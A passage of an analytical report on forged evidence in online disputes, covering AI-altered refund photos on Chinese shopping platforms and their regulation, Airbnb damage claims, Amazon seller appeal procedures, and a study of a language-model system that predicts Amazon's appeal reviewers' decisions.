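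Checking the invoices was a verification action that would have worked no matter how good the picture was. Airbnb requires receipts or invoices for extra cleaning costs, so a reviewer usually has a supplier's name to look up. A forger could copy a real plumber's letterhead, but a phone call to the plumber would expose the forgery. Press accounts of the Manhattan case mention photos and a list of damaged items but no invoices, so there may have been no supplier to call.

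Airbnb sided with the guest in both cases, but the sample is badly skewed, because newspapers can report a photo as forged only if someone has spotted the forgery. Other disputes have gone either way. Which? describes a guest called Rosemary, whom Airbnb asked for £195 over a broken hot tub in Norfolk. She insisted she hadn't broken it, and the claim was dropped, apparently without press involvement. A consumer advocate's column, *Locked out and charged $385 for getting into my Airbnb*, tells a guest who had kept videos and messages that Airbnb had "almost reflexively sided with the host".

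### The newspaper as an appeal body

The Guardian's enquiry seems to be the only thing that changed in the coffee table case between the guest's appeal and Airbnb's reversal. Airbnb might have been about to accept her appeal anyway, but the timing makes that unlikely. Its terms also don't entitle a guest who wins an appeal to a refund of her whole booking. Sykes Cottages, a British rental company, similarly refunded a £400 bond in full after Which? contacted it about Max Rüther, whose appeals it had repeatedly brushed off. Sykes had kept the bond and asked for £38 more after his parents' bed frame snapped on the third night, although the owner had replaced a simple wooden bed with a tweed one.

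The advocate's column recommends writing to Airbnb's executives without going through a journalist. In the advocate's experience, they read their email and often get disputes resolved faster. Either way, the complaint reaches somebody with the authority to overrule the first reviewer and a reason to care about the outcome.

A press enquiry makes a concession more likely whether or not the guest is telling the truth, because £4,269 is a small price for Airbnb to pay for a less damaging story. The refund is therefore weak evidence that the photos were forged. A guest who had cracked the table but made a convincing claim about AI might have got the same refund. Journalists also choose cases that will interest readers, and a forged photo of a Manhattan flat will interest more readers than a dispute over a £125 deposit and a hole in a rug.

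## Refund claims with AI-made photos in Chinese e-commerce

A newspaper covered the Manhattan host's claim of more than £12,000, but most false claims are too small to attract press attention. On China's shopping platforms, a merchant may lose 20 yuan (a little under $3) to a buyer who has altered a photo of some fruit, and the platform may pay the refund before the merchant has read the complaint.

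### How refund-only spread

Under a refund-only ruling, the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods. Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace, introduced the policy in 2021 for perishable food, according to TechNode (2025). Returning a cheap item can cost more than the item is worth, and fruit can't be resold after a week in the post. 路 and 隋 (2026) note in *啄木鸟消费观察｜“仅退款”换马甲？* ("Has 'refund-only' just changed its clothes?"), a China National Radio report, that the policy originally saved merchants money too.

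Competition then spread refund-only well beyond fruit. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, adopted it in late 2023, when consumers were spending little and Pinduoduo was doing well, as Caixin Global (2024) reported. Taobao and JD.com followed that December, according to The Star's *New refund policies from Alibaba’s Taobao and JD.com spark fears* (2024). The policy came to cover every kind of product, and platforms replaced merchants in deciding when to apply it. Platforms wanted to attract shoppers and to punish false advertising and shoddy goods. They could also be generous because merchants paid for the refunds.

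Chinese shoppers mostly pay the platform by mobile wallet or bank debit, so they take disputes to the platform instead of filing a chargeback with a card issuer.

### How a request gets approved

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the approval process from the accounts of people who work in it. Price matters most for cheap goods. An outsourced after-sales worker for Taobao said the platform approves refund-only requests of up to 20 yuan more or less directly and treats them as an internal loss, which suggests that Taobao absorbs some of these refunds itself. For larger amounts, workers check whether the buyer's description matches the evidence.

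The second trigger is what the buyer writes to the merchant. Software monitors their chat, and if the buyer's words suggest that the conflict is escalating, the platform can step in and often grants the refund. A seller of makeup brushes said this could happen after a single exchange, sometimes without her knowing.

Platforms also consider the buyer's record. One merchant said that a normal account gets its first few refund requests approved directly, while requests from an account that asks for refunds unusually often go to a person. Zhang and colleagues classify Douyin as deciding by price and Taobao by the customer's credit standing. Not all platforms leave the decision to software. A worker at Dewu, another shopping platform, thought that refund-only requests should generally not go through automatically, because they can signal abuse.

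### The rules since 2025

In April 2025 Chinese officials told the platforms that by July they must stop forcing merchants to give refunds without returns, and that only merchants could start such refunds after that, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025). The same week Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and the video platforms Douyin and Kuaishou put new after-sales rules out for comment and promised not to intervene unnecessarily, according to Caixin Global (2025). Fan (2025), in *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules*, described these changes as the end of the refund-only policy.

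Binding rules took effect on 1 February 2026. Mok (2026), in *Measures for the Oversight of the Rules of Online Trading Platforms*, sums them up as a ban on using platform rules to make merchants bear after-sales responsibilities. The text itself, 国家市场监督管理总局、国家互联网信息办公室's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), issued by the market and internet regulators, goes further in some places:

- Article 27 forbids platforms to force merchants, openly or in disguise, to give refunds without returns.
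- Article 21 requires a fair division of the burden of proof. A platform that lightens one side's burden must act against people who abuse this.
- Article 19 gives merchants and buyers an appeal against measures that harm their interests. If software alone handles the appeal, the person appealing can insist on a human decision.

Article 19 resembles the complaint right in the EU's Digital Services Act, except that the merchant must request human review. It may also cover refunds, which the EU right probably does not. But the article also requires the platform to explain which rule the person broke, and a platform could argue that it isn't accusing the merchant of breaking any rule when it decides a refund claim.

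A platform that breaches Article 27 faces punishment under the E-Commerce Law, and one that unreasonably restricts appeals faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). But the measures list no fine for ignoring a request for a human decision or for dividing the burden of proof unfairly. Regulators can summon the managers responsible and tell them to correct the problem.

Nine months later, several merchants told 路 and 隋 that little had changed except the name. Platforms now call it an "advance refund" or "refund without return", but they still pay the buyer first and leave the merchant to recover the goods. Chen Yinjiang, a consumer law scholar, considers this a disguised form of coercion of merchants, which the measures prohibit, if the platform has not checked the claim properly. A durian seller, Mr Cheng, said that such refunds still made up 3 to 4 percent of his monthly transactions.

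### Interviews with merchants and platform workers

Zhang and colleagues published the fullest account of forged refund claims in June 2026. They interviewed 29 people, 17 with experience as merchants and 13 who had worked for platforms, with one person in both groups. Most of the merchants sold on Taobao, Pinduoduo or Douyin, and their goods ranged from fruit to furniture. Seven of the platform workers had worked for Pinduoduo. The interviews averaged 48 minutes, and two of the researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

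Merchants and workers described photos altered to show mouldy durians, cracked shoes and discoloured clothes. A woman who had sold fruit for eight years found that somebody had used one altered photo to claim refunds from four shops at once. A Pinduoduo service worker said the dispute chatbot cannot recognise AI-made images and may file them as quality problems. Merchants also said that platforms often let a refund stand after the merchant found the discrepancy and sent in evidence. One toy seller got her 50 yuan back after the media took an interest.

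Interviewees also described buyers who cheated without AI, by ripping clothes, breaking mirrors or returning a counterfeit in place of the original. AI mainly makes false claims easier, since buyers no longer have to damage an item they want to keep.

These interviews show how false claims can succeed, but not how often they do. The researchers recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud, interviewed no fraudsters, and had no platform data to check the accounts against. Merchants may have missed good forgeries and may have mistaken some honest buyers for liars. The 20-yuan limit was reported by one worker on one platform. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that proving their case was a far greater burden for them than making the claim was for the buyer. This is good evidence that the grievance is common, but the sample can't show what share of Chinese merchants have it.

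### A forty-minute appeal

In late April 2026, a merchant, Mr Cheng, sold a durian for 190.71 yuan. The buyer sent a photo showing one side of the fruit firm and the other black with mould. This seemed odd to him because he had shipped it chilled for next-day delivery. His staff asked for one continuous video of both sides, but the buyer refused and swore at them.

The platform granted the refund at about 10:50 a.m. The seller appealed with a video of the fruit being packed, and the platform rejected his appeal by about 11:30.

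The fruit seller's video, like the cup seller's snapshot, showed only that the goods were sound when they left. In a refund-only claim the buyer doesn't send the fruit back, so it can't be used to settle the question. The best check was a continuous video from the buyer, who refused to make one, but the platform paid anyway.

When he asked why the platform had believed the photo, he learned that the buyer's account was new and had no history of malicious refunds. But every new account has a clean history, whether it belongs to an honest first-time buyer or to a cheat who opened it that morning:

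P(no bad refunds | new account, honest) = P(no bad refunds | new account, cheat) = 1

The clean record should not have changed the platform's estimate at all, though it would be informative for an account with two hundred orders.

Having a reviewer study the photo more closely helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which people told AI-made images from real ones 61 percent of the time. Suppose a reviewer is that accurate on both kinds, and 5 in every 100 claims use a fake photo. The reviewer would correctly flag about 3 of the 5 fakes and wrongly flag about 37 of the 95 real photos, so only about 8 percent of the flagged photos would be fake. A platform that refused refunds on that basis would mostly be refusing honest people. Merchants who know their goods may do better than the test subjects, but image generators have also improved since 2023.

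The image file itself offers little evidence of how it was made. A lawyer quoted in the Workers' Daily article *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026) explains that platforms compress uploaded pictures, so data about their origin may disappear. Merchants then face scripted replies and have no effective way to reach a person. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that his shop's detection tool mainly looks for watermarks, which a forger can remove.

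The Dewu worker said that a claim goes through by default if staff cannot find a problem with it. A Pinduoduo worker said that merchants' appeals fail because the rules lean towards the consumer, and that only high-value cases have a chance. The toy seller said she could win with a complete set of records, including camera footage of every shipment. A durian seller already keeps much of this record by filming each box, but it was not enough.

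Merchants who insist on a return don't always get the goods back. 路 and 隋 retell the case of Liu Feng, a merchant in Hunan whose buyer sent back cotton swabs instead of a Bluetooth speaker. The refund went out as soon as a parcel station received the parcel. Liu had not filmed himself opening it, so he could not show what was inside.

Mr Cheng went looking for his buyer, but the delivery address, in a neighbouring province, was a collection point, and the name on the order was an alias. He hired a lawyer, narrowed the area down with the courier's help, and went from door to door checking bins until he found his own packaging. The buyer insisted that the fruit had been mouldy. On a second trip he took a file of evidence to the police, and the buyer admitted that the photo was forged. It is unclear from the reports whether she had used AI. The platform reopened the case and reimbursed his 190.71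 yuan only after her admission, by which time he had spent more than 5,000 yuan.

### The arithmetic of a 20-yuan claim

One fruit merchant in the interviews said her profit was about 1 yuan an order. Suppose a seller with that margin ships a 20-yuan box of cherries that cost her 19 yuan to buy, pack and send, and the buyer gets a refund with a fake photo. If she bears the refund herself, she needs 19 honest orders to make up the loss.

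To contest it, somebody has to find the packing video, write the appeal and chase the answer. Half an hour of a clerk's time at 25 yuan an hour (my assumption) costs 12.50 yuan. If *s* is the chance of winning, the appeal is worth making when

*s* × 20 > 12.50, which means *s* > 63%.

An angry buyer may also leave a bad review, which can push the shop down the search results. Several merchants said a bad review costs more than a few lost sales. If contesting a claim raises the chance of a bad review by half, and the review would cost the merchant 10 yuan in lost profit, she needs an 88 percent chance of winning for contesting to be worthwhile. No one interviewed described odds that high for cheap goods, so she does best to give the refund.

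Each shop reasons the same way, and the buyer can use the photo again.

| Shops that receive the claim | Loss per shop | Total refunds | Cost if every shop appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 yuan | 20 yuan | 12.50 yuan |
| 4 | 20 yuan | 80 yuan | 50 yuan |
| 100 | 20 yuan | 2,000 yuan | 1,250 yuan |
| 250 | 20 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 3,125 yuan |

A search like Mr Cheng's would cost 5,000 yuan, as much as 250 shops' refunds of 20 yuan each. If 100 shops shared the bill, each would pay 50 yuan to recover 20. Merchants therefore can't make claims this small worth pursuing by working together, unless doing so costs almost nothing.

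In June 2026 a fruit seller posted a phone number in a merchants' chat group and asked who else had sold durians to the buyer using it. By the next morning dozens of shops had reported suspicious claims, according to 大象新闻's *多家水果电商称遭同一男子网图骗赔 骗子手法曝光* (2026). One had lost more than 2,900 yuan over seven orders. The man had used several accounts and spaced his orders about two weeks apart, so no single claim stood out. These are the sellers' allegations, and they suspected he used photos taken from the web or staged with discarded fruit, rather than AI-made ones.

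The platform has every claim, photo, address and phone number on its own service, so it could make the same comparison without relying on a chat group. A buyer who generates a new picture for each shop would defeat a search for duplicate photos, but would still need a delivery address for the fruit. Zhang and colleagues propose that platforms also share such signals with each other.

### What honest buyers stand to lose

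Refund-only is a good rule for a buyer whose cherries really are rotten. He has no reason to post them back, and 20 yuan is not worth an argument. Chen Yinjiang criticizes the platforms but thinks the policy is good for law-abiding consumers and that cheats are a minority.

Requiring more proof from everyone would hurt these buyers most. Suppose a platform receives 100 claims, 5 of them false, and requires a continuous video for each. If the rule stops all five cheats but makes ten of the 95 honest buyers give up, it prevents five wrongful refunds and causes ten wrongful denials. That would help fruit sellers but leave buyers as a group worse off.

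Instead of asking for proof, some merchants test buyers by offering an exchange or a return, on the theory that a cheat only wants cash. That may work for clothes, but an honest buyer of spoiled fruit may also want only cash. Other merchants agree to a refund if the buyer destroys the item. Li Ran, who runs a clothes shop, made this deal with a buyer who complained about the size. The buyer sent a photo of a garment with suspiciously even zigzag cuts, and its bow and pattern were missing. When Li pointed out these flaws, the buyer dropped the request but filed it again the next day, and the platform refunded the buyer despite Li's objection.

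Sellers have also used fabricated pictures. *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026) describes a November survey by China Youth Daily in which 81.5 percent of 1,334 respondents had noticed more AI-generated product images in that year's sales. One student waited a month for a dress and received a wrinkled garment with a different hemline. The survey did not measure how many sellers cheated, but buyers like this student need a refund system that does not treat the merchant's pictures as accurate by default.

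### Forgers the police caught

In the best-known case, a seafood seller in Jiangsu named Gao sent eight live crabs, four male and four female, to a customer in November 2025. The next day the customer sent photos and videos of six dead crabs, and Gao refunded 195 yuan ($27). Gao approved the wrongful refund herself, without any software, according to Li (2025), in *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*.

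When she looked again, she noticed that the legs stuck up stiffly and that the flaps on the undersides were turned in a way she had not seen in dead crabs. One video showed two males and four females, and another showed three of each. Either count could have come from a box with four of each, but the same six crabs could not match both. Differences between two images of the same thing exposed the forgery, as they had with the Airbnb guest's coffee table.

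Gao posted a video about the case and received a privacy complaint and threatening messages in response. She reported the buyer to the police in Guangzhou on 28 November. The police found that the buyer had made the video in the refund claim with a phone, and imposed eight days of administrative detention, a penalty that Chinese police can impose without a trial. Gao got her money back. Mr Cheng's buyer was detained for seven days.

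Repeat offenders can face criminal prosecution. In January 2026 a platform told the police in Hengshan, a county in Hunan, that a local man kept buying expensive fruit and claiming refunds with pictures of rot. According to 央视新闻's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, officers traced him through internet addresses and order data and found 75 phones at his home. In four months he had placed more than 100 orders, faked the rot with AI editing software and resold the sound fruit, worth over 16,000 yuan.

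The man repaid everything before the verdict. A judge explained that the offence alone would have meant six to nine months in prison, possibly suspended, but he had a fraud conviction from 2024. The court gave him a year in prison and a fine of 5,000 yuan.

The platform noticed him because it could see his orders across many shops. Some such patterns take longer to detect. In November 2026 police in Xi'an detained a woman who, they said, had ordered snacks from the grocery chain Hema more than 400 times over three years and got every order refunded.

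Because of his fraud, several platforms marked the whole of Hengshan County as high-risk, and merchants refused to ship durians or cherries to addresses there.

### eBay and Vinted

Evidence from Western marketplaces is much thinner. Zhang and colleagues list eBay among the platforms that can refund a buyer without a return, and note that it does not disclose its criteria. The other evidence is anecdotal. Miss C, the eBay seller who went to the British ombudsman, ended up without her item or her money, as Mr Cheng did at first, but her case doesn't establish whether the buyer lied, let alone what tools the buyer used. Vinted's sellers, who depend on the company's own terms, could end up in the same position. Individual complaints can't be used to estimate how often forged pictures cause such losses.

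## Seller appeals at Amazon, and an AI system that helps decide them

The evidence on Amazon is better than that on eBay or Vinted, because a Purdue University researcher and two Amazon employees have examined a set of its appeal files. Their study covers sellers Amazon had blocked. Sellers who have lost money to a refund use separate procedures, and both groups can go on to arbitration or a small claims court.

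### A blocked account or listing

Suppose a man sells branded coffee grinders in Amazon's US store, and Amazon deactivates his account because it suspects they are counterfeit. Under Amazon's *Appeal an account deactivation or listing removal*, he appeals through his Account Health page, where he may have to fill in a questionnaire, pass a quiz, upload documents or acknowledge a violation. If he thinks Amazon has made a mistake, he can explain why. Amazon expects to reply within two days and may ask for more documents.

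A suspended seller may not know what he has to disprove. Amazon promises in its seller agreement to give the reason for a suspension, unless it believes this would hinder a fraud investigation or help the seller get around its safeguards. A seller whom Amazon wrongly suspects of forging an invoice could therefore get a vaguer notice than one who shipped late. Amazon can also permanently keep a suspended seller's sales proceeds if it determines that he used the account for fraud, and it will pay him nothing further until he wins his appeal.

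A seller who has lost only a listing can appeal from the same page or edit the listing to comply. Amazon's *Seller Challenge launches for Account Health Assurance* describes one more review that some sellers can request if the standard appeals fail. They get three such challenges every 180 days, and Amazon aims to decide each within 48 hours. The listing stays down in the meantime, according to PPC Land's *Amazon introduces Seller Challenge feature for enforcement appeals*.

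Seller Challenge is open only to members of Account Health Assurance, an Amazon programme for sellers with good records. The programme requires a score of at least 250 for six months. Amazon deducts points for policy violations, so a violation that it records by mistake can make a seller ineligible for the review that might have corrected it. Amazon can also remove a seller from the programme immediately if it believes the seller has committed fraud.

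### Refunds taken from the seller

The A-to-z Guarantee protects buyers when the seller, rather than Amazon, ships the goods. The buyer normally has to contact the seller first, and the seller has 48 hours to respond. Amazon lists eleven situations in which it then grants a claim automatically, such as a late delivery or a parcel without tracking. Most of them depend on courier data or Amazon's message logs, which a buyer can't easily fake. But a false complaint about a product's condition also succeeds automatically if the seller doesn't answer the return request in time.

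In other cases Amazon investigates and may ask the seller for his side. He has 72 hours to reply and can't attach files to the reply, according to Amazon's *How to respond to an A-to-z Guarantee claim*. He has to send photos through the separate buyer messaging system. If he loses, he has 30 days to appeal with new information, according to Amazon's *Appeal an A-to-z Guarantee claim*. Amazon may return his money, or only stop counting the claim in his order defect rate, a measure of bad orders that it uses to judge sellers.

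A second scheme, SAFE-T, covers refunds that Amazon issues on the seller's behalf. For some returns, Amazon refunds the buyer when the courier first scans the parcel, before anyone has opened it. If the parcel contains the wrong item, such as an old shoe, the seller can claim the money back. In *Filing SAFE-T claims* (KJ_Amazon), an Amazon staff member advises sellers to include many photos, such as pictures of the damage, the packaging and the return label. But a dishonest seller could photograph an old shoe beside a return label, so such photos don't prove that the shoe came out of the parcel. The weight that the courier recorded for the parcel would be independent evidence.

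SAFE-T excludes orders that Amazon refunded through an A-to-z claim, so the rules a seller must follow depend on how the buyer complains. In 2026, Amazon halved the US filing window for SAFE-T claims to 30 days (*US SAFE-T claim filing window changes to 30 days on Feb 16*). Amazon's *Update to FBA inventory reimbursement claim windows* gives separate deadlines for stock that Amazon stores and ships. For these claims, the seller depends on Amazon's warehouse records.

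| Dispute | Seller must act within | Further review |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked account | None stated | Amazon may ask for more documents |
| Removed listing | None stated | Seller Challenge, for qualifying sellers |
| A-to-z refund | 72 hours to answer questions, 30 days to appeal | None stated |
| SAFE-T claim | 30 days from the refund or the return's delivery, whichever is later | One appeal, within 7 days |
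| Stock lost or damaged in Amazon's warehouse | 60 days from the reported loss | Re-evaluation within 90 days of the claim |

Sellers complain about these procedures on Amazon's own forums, though their posts give only one side of a dispute. In *A-Z Wrongly Granted*, a British shoe seller, Seller_3imSzMMvs3m51, reported sending 16 appeals after a buyer returned a different, dirty pair, and getting the same standard refusal each time. In *A-to-Z Claim Granted for Empty Box Return*, Seller_6oA09Nhj52unl wrote that Amazon had ignored proof that a buyer sent back an empty headphone box. An Amazon employee replied that the seller had missed a 72-hour request for information. Both may be right, since the seller could have missed the deadline and still have received an empty box.

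### Arbitration and small claims court

Sellers in the US and Canada agree to settle disputes with Amazon by binding arbitration, or in a small claims court in Washington State if the claim qualifies. The American Arbitration Association runs the arbitration and its fee schedule applies. The seller first has to send Amazon's agent a letter describing the claim. For claims under $50,000 that seek only money, the hearing should take place within 90 days of the arbitrator's appointment.

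An arbitrator could hear testimony from the wholesaler who supplied the grinders, which the appeal form has no obvious place for. But the arbitrator must apply the agreement, which excludes lost profits and caps Amazon's liability at what the seller paid it for the service in the previous six months. The agreement also bars sellers from bringing a case as a group, so 500 sellers with the same $40 complaint need 500 cases. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* moved these terms to a new section and kept the arbitration and class action language. Business sellers in the EU have further rights under EU rules.

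### Why second reviewers change the result

The second reviewers whom Du and colleagues studied recheck only rejected appeals. They can correct wrongful denials, but they can't catch a forged invoice that the first reviewer accepted, because they never see that appeal.

Suppose the grinder seller sends an invoice from a wholesaler in Ohio. The first reviewer has never heard of the firm and rejects the appeal. The second reads the same invoice, finds the wholesaler in a supplier database, calls it, and learns that it sold him 200 grinders. The checks Du and colleagues list include consulting outside supplier databases, validating invoices and comparing transaction logs.

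Overturned cases involved, on average, 144 percent more verification actions than upheld ones, which is consistent with extra checks causing reversals but doesn't establish it. A reviewer can reject an appeal after one failed check, such as a wholesaler denying that it knows the seller, but may need several successful checks to approve one. Overturned cases would then show more checks even if reviewers were equally thorough every time. The study also compares overturned cases with upheld ones, while a direct test would compare the first and second reviewers' actions in the same case. The table presents the averages as the software's count of actions, so they are probably not a log of what reviewers did.

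One case from the study shows how the checks accumulate. In January 2025 a customer complained that a food product had arrived three months past its expiry date. Amazon had stored and shipped it, so it was unclear whether the seller or the warehouse was at fault. The seller sent purchase orders, stock records and proof that older stock went out first, and on a second appeal added an outside inspection of a warehouse. In May the reviewers checked directly with the supplier and counted one defect in 4,523 transactions. The seller won 107 days after the case began.

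The evidence in that case came first from the seller, then from an inspector, and finally from the supplier. Amazon also relied on its check of the supplier from a separate appeal. Reusing a check saves time, but if a fake supplier passes once, the next seller that uses it benefits too.

### How the software works through an appeal

Du and colleagues built software that predicts the second reviewer's decision. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.0, an Anthropic language model, without retraining. The researchers first had software turn past case files into chains of evidence, verification action, factor and decision, with one chain for each reviewer. Where the reviewers disagreed, the software linked the first reviewer's factor to the one that replaced it. For the grinders, it would link "supplier not verified" to "supplier relationship confirmed" and include the action that made the difference.

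A new appeal goes through these steps:

1. The software reads the file and lists the first reviewer's grounds for rejection.
2. It finds the 20 most similar past cases and narrows them to five.
3. In those cases, it looks up how second reviewers dealt with the same grounds and which checks they made.
4. It adapts the checks to the new case, for example "verify the wholesaler in Ohio".
5. It searches the file for evidence that supports each check.
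6. It recommends reinstating the seller, keeping the block, or requesting more information.

The fifth step is a simple rule. For a check *a* and a case file *E*,

status(*a*) = Verified if some item *e* in *E* supports *a*, and Missing otherwise.

A partial match does not count. If a critical check is missing, the software can't recommend reinstatement and requests more information. For example, if nobody has called the Ohio wholesaler and nothing else in the file confirms that it exists, the correct output is a request, however neat the invoice looks. The rule is meant to prevent the software from stating that the supplier's documents "appear authentic" when it has no way to tell, as a plain language model might.

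But the software doesn't call the wholesaler either. "Verified" means that the file contains supporting evidence, which the seller may have supplied. Du and colleagues also merge different ways of reaching the same goal into one action, so a registry lookup, a comparison of documents and a call to a third party all become "verify supplier legitimacy". These checks are not equally strong. A forger who writes both an invoice and a matching letter from the wholesaler will pass a comparison of the two, but would find it harder to get a fake firm into a state registry.

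It also matters who answers the request. A reviewer who looks up the wholesaler's number and calls adds independent evidence to the file. Asking the seller for the supplier's registration certificate, one of the study's examples, helps honest sellers respond but also shows dishonest ones which document to forge next.

Before any of this starts, another model converts screenshots and scanned invoices into structured text about 80 percent shorter than a full transcription. This conversion loses some evidence. For example, an altered date in a slightly different typeface would probably come out as an ordinary date.

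### The scores

The researchers tested the software on past cases they had kept out of its library, comparing its answers with the second reviewers' decisions. Their paper gives percentages but not counts, so the counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages, which fit only certain test sizes.

| Method | Agreement with second reviewers | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% | 17 of 24 |
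| Language model that can request information | 87.5% | 21 of 24 |
| Majority vote of similar past cases | 37.0% | 10 of 27 |
| Language model given similar past cases | 63.0% | 17 of 27 |
| The same, able to request information | 66.7% | 18 of 27 |
| Full system | 95.8% | 23 of 24 |

Du and colleagues describe a test set of 27 cases, so some runs may have left out three. Fractions such as 34 of 48 would also fit the percentages, but 48 exceeds the stated 27 cases. The three simpler methods that relied on similar cases were therefore probably tested on a slightly different set from the full system and the two methods that used no past cases.

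With so few cases, small differences mean little. The full system beat the language model with the request option by two cases. If the two were equally good, each case on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one, so two differences would go the same way half the time. The full system beat the plain model by six cases. Even if they differed on only those six, chance would make all six favour the same system about once in 32 comparisons. That is reasonable evidence that the full system is better than the plain model, but it doesn't show how much the library of past cases adds.

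Second reviewers had overturned 19 of the 27 test cases, so a program that always answered "reinstate" would have scored 70.4 percent, about the same as the plain language model. The scoring also favors the versions that can request information. A request counts as agreement when the second reviewer settled the case with an internal tool that the software could not use. This is a sensible way to score a tool that supports human reviewers, but part of the rise from 70.8 to 87.5 percent may come from cases where the software requested information instead of deciding.

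Amazon has run the system on live appeals since 17 January 2026. In the first 136 cases it agreed with the second reviewer 132 times, or 97.1 percent. The abstract gives 96.3 percent, which would be 131 cases. The published precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct the full results:

| Software's answer | Reviewer reinstated | Reviewer kept the block | Reviewer asked for more |
|---|---|---|---|
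| Reinstate | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the block | 1 | 84 | 0 |
| Request information | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The software never reinstated a seller whom the reviewers kept blocked. Du and colleagues call this a critical safety characteristic. With only 47 reinstatements, though, seeing no errors is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent.

They attribute the four disagreements to checks that only humans could make, such as looking in a physical stock bin, and say the software requested information in those cases. That explanation fits three of the four. In the fourth, the figures imply that the software recommended keeping the block on a seller whom the reviewer reinstated, which is a wrongful denial by the reviewers' standard.

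The live results also fit poorly with the study's explanation of why reviewers disagree. If second reviewers usually reverse decisions because of facts from outside the file, software that reads only the file should often be unable to decide. Yet it gave a definite answer in 132 cases and matched the reviewer in 131 of them. Sellers may already have supplied the missing facts, or the files may have included notes of checks already made. Reviewers may also have seen the software's answer first and leaned towards it, but Du and colleagues do not say whether they could see it.

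### Agreement is not accuracy

The study treats the second reviewer's decision as the correct answer. Let *h* be the share of cases that the reviewers decide correctly, *s* the share that the software decides correctly, and *d* the share on which they disagree. One can be right where the other is wrong only if they disagree, so

|*s* − *h*| ≤ *d*.

In the live run, the software and the reviewers disagreed in 4 of 136 cases, so *d* was about 3 percent. The software's accuracy is therefore within about three points of the reviewers' accuracy, *h*, which the study doesn't estimate. If *h* is 95 percent, the software is right between 92 and 98 percent of the time, and if *h* is 75 percent, between 72 and 78 percent.

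Suppose the grinders are counterfeit and the Ohio wholesaler doesn't exist. The seller forges an invoice, and the first reviewer rejects it because nothing confirms the supplier. He then sends a forged letter from the wholesaler. The second reviewer finds that the letter matches the invoice and reinstates him. The software recommends reinstatement for the same reason. The agreement score is perfect, but customers keep receiving fake grinders. If the second reviewer and the software had both rejected a genuine invoice because the wholesaler was too small to appear in a database, the score would also be perfect, and an honest seller would stay blocked.

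Such an error also affects later decisions, because the forged case enters the library as a successful appeal and the software may treat a matching letter as sufficient for the next seller.

Calling the supplier would tell a reviewer more about whether an invoice is genuine than rereading the documents would. Suppose one in five invoices in these appeals is forged, so the odds that an invoice is genuine are 4 to 1. If 98 percent of genuine invoices and 90 percent of forged ones pass a careful reading, the odds for an invoice that passes are 4 × 0.98 / 0.90, or about 4.4 to 1, and a reviewer who accepts it will still be wrong almost one time in five. If suppliers confirm 95 percent of genuine invoices and only 5 percent of forged ones, the odds for a confirmed invoice are 4 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 76 to 1, and the reviewer will be wrong about one time in 77. These rates are invented, but a check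 is useful whenever forged and genuine invoices get very different results. The reviewer has to get the phone number from somewhere other than the invoice, since a forger can print their own number there and answer the call.

Amazon could call the suppliers in a random sample of decided appeals to estimate how often its reviewers are right. The sample would need to include appeals that the first reviewer approved, because those never get a second review.

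### Forged complaints from rivals

In some cases the false evidence is in the complaint that led Amazon to act, and the blocked seller is the victim. In 2023 Amazon sued several sellers, alleging that they had sent it thousands of false copyright complaints about other people's listings. About 3,850 came from an account called Sidesk, 229 from Dhuog and 59 from Vivcic, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Sues Sellers for Abusing Their Takedown Request System*.

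According to Amazon, the accused joined Brand Registry, its programme for brand owners, then copied product photos from the Amazon store onto disposable websites and used those sites as proof that they owned the pictures. A reviewer who compared a listing with such a website would find identical photos, which would make the complaint look valid. The website's registration date and Amazon's record of when the seller uploaded the photo would be more useful. The upload date is more reliable, because a forger could buy an old web address but couldn't change Amazon's record.

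Amazon said in its court filing that the scheme worked "in limited circumstances", in which Amazon temporarily took down material from some listings, but it did not say how many. Amazon closed the accounts and, according to The Fashion Law's *Amazon Files DMCA Lawsuits in “New Offensive” Against Bad Actors*, asked the court to make financial institutions hand over the proceeds. These are Amazon's allegations against its own users, although it had the complaints on file and could check the photos against its store.

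Each targeted seller would have seen only the complaint against their own listing. Amazon could see that one account had filed all 3,850 complaints, which made the abuse much easier to detect. That volume might also count as frequent misuse under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

Looking up a public register doesn't always help either. PYMNTS's *Amazon Files Lawsuit Targeting Allegedly False Trademark Infringement Notices* reported that in September 2024 Amazon sued other companies and individuals it accused of obtaining invalid trademarks or filing fake complaints to remove competitors. A reviewer who looked up an improperly obtained trademark would find a real entry. To discover that the application behind it was false, the reviewer would have to investigate whether the applicant had ever used the name.

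A seller can also sue the rival directly. *Amazon Merchant Takedown Notice Attack Spills Over to Court*, on Eric Goldman's blog, covers a case in which one Amazon merchant, GM Photo, accused another, Focus Camera, of sending Amazon takedown notices it knew were false. The court let GM's claim for interference with its business go ahead, but at that stage it had to assume GM's allegations were true and had not yet fully considered Focus's evidence.

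## App store appeals by developers and account holders

A developer who loses a place in Apple's App Store can no longer reach most iPhone users, whereas a seller whom Amazon blocks can move to eBay. Apple and Google Play, the main store for Android phones, both let developers appeal when the store rejects an app, removes one that is on sale or closes a developer's account. In 2025 Apple restored about one in 400 of the apps it removed, and about the same share of the developer accounts it closed.

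### Appealing to Apple

If Apple rejects an app update, it tells the developer which guideline the app breaks in App Store Connect, its website for developers. Some rejections are easy to fix. For example, an app may fail because the developer left out a login that the reviewers need, according to Apple's *App Review*. The developer can reply with screenshots and documents, or correct the app and resubmit it.

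Developers who think the reviewers misunderstood their app or treated them unfairly can appeal to Apple's App Review Board. A reply in *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, advises giving specific reasons why the app complies and filing only one appeal per rejection. If Apple also rejects a corrected version, they can presumably appeal again.

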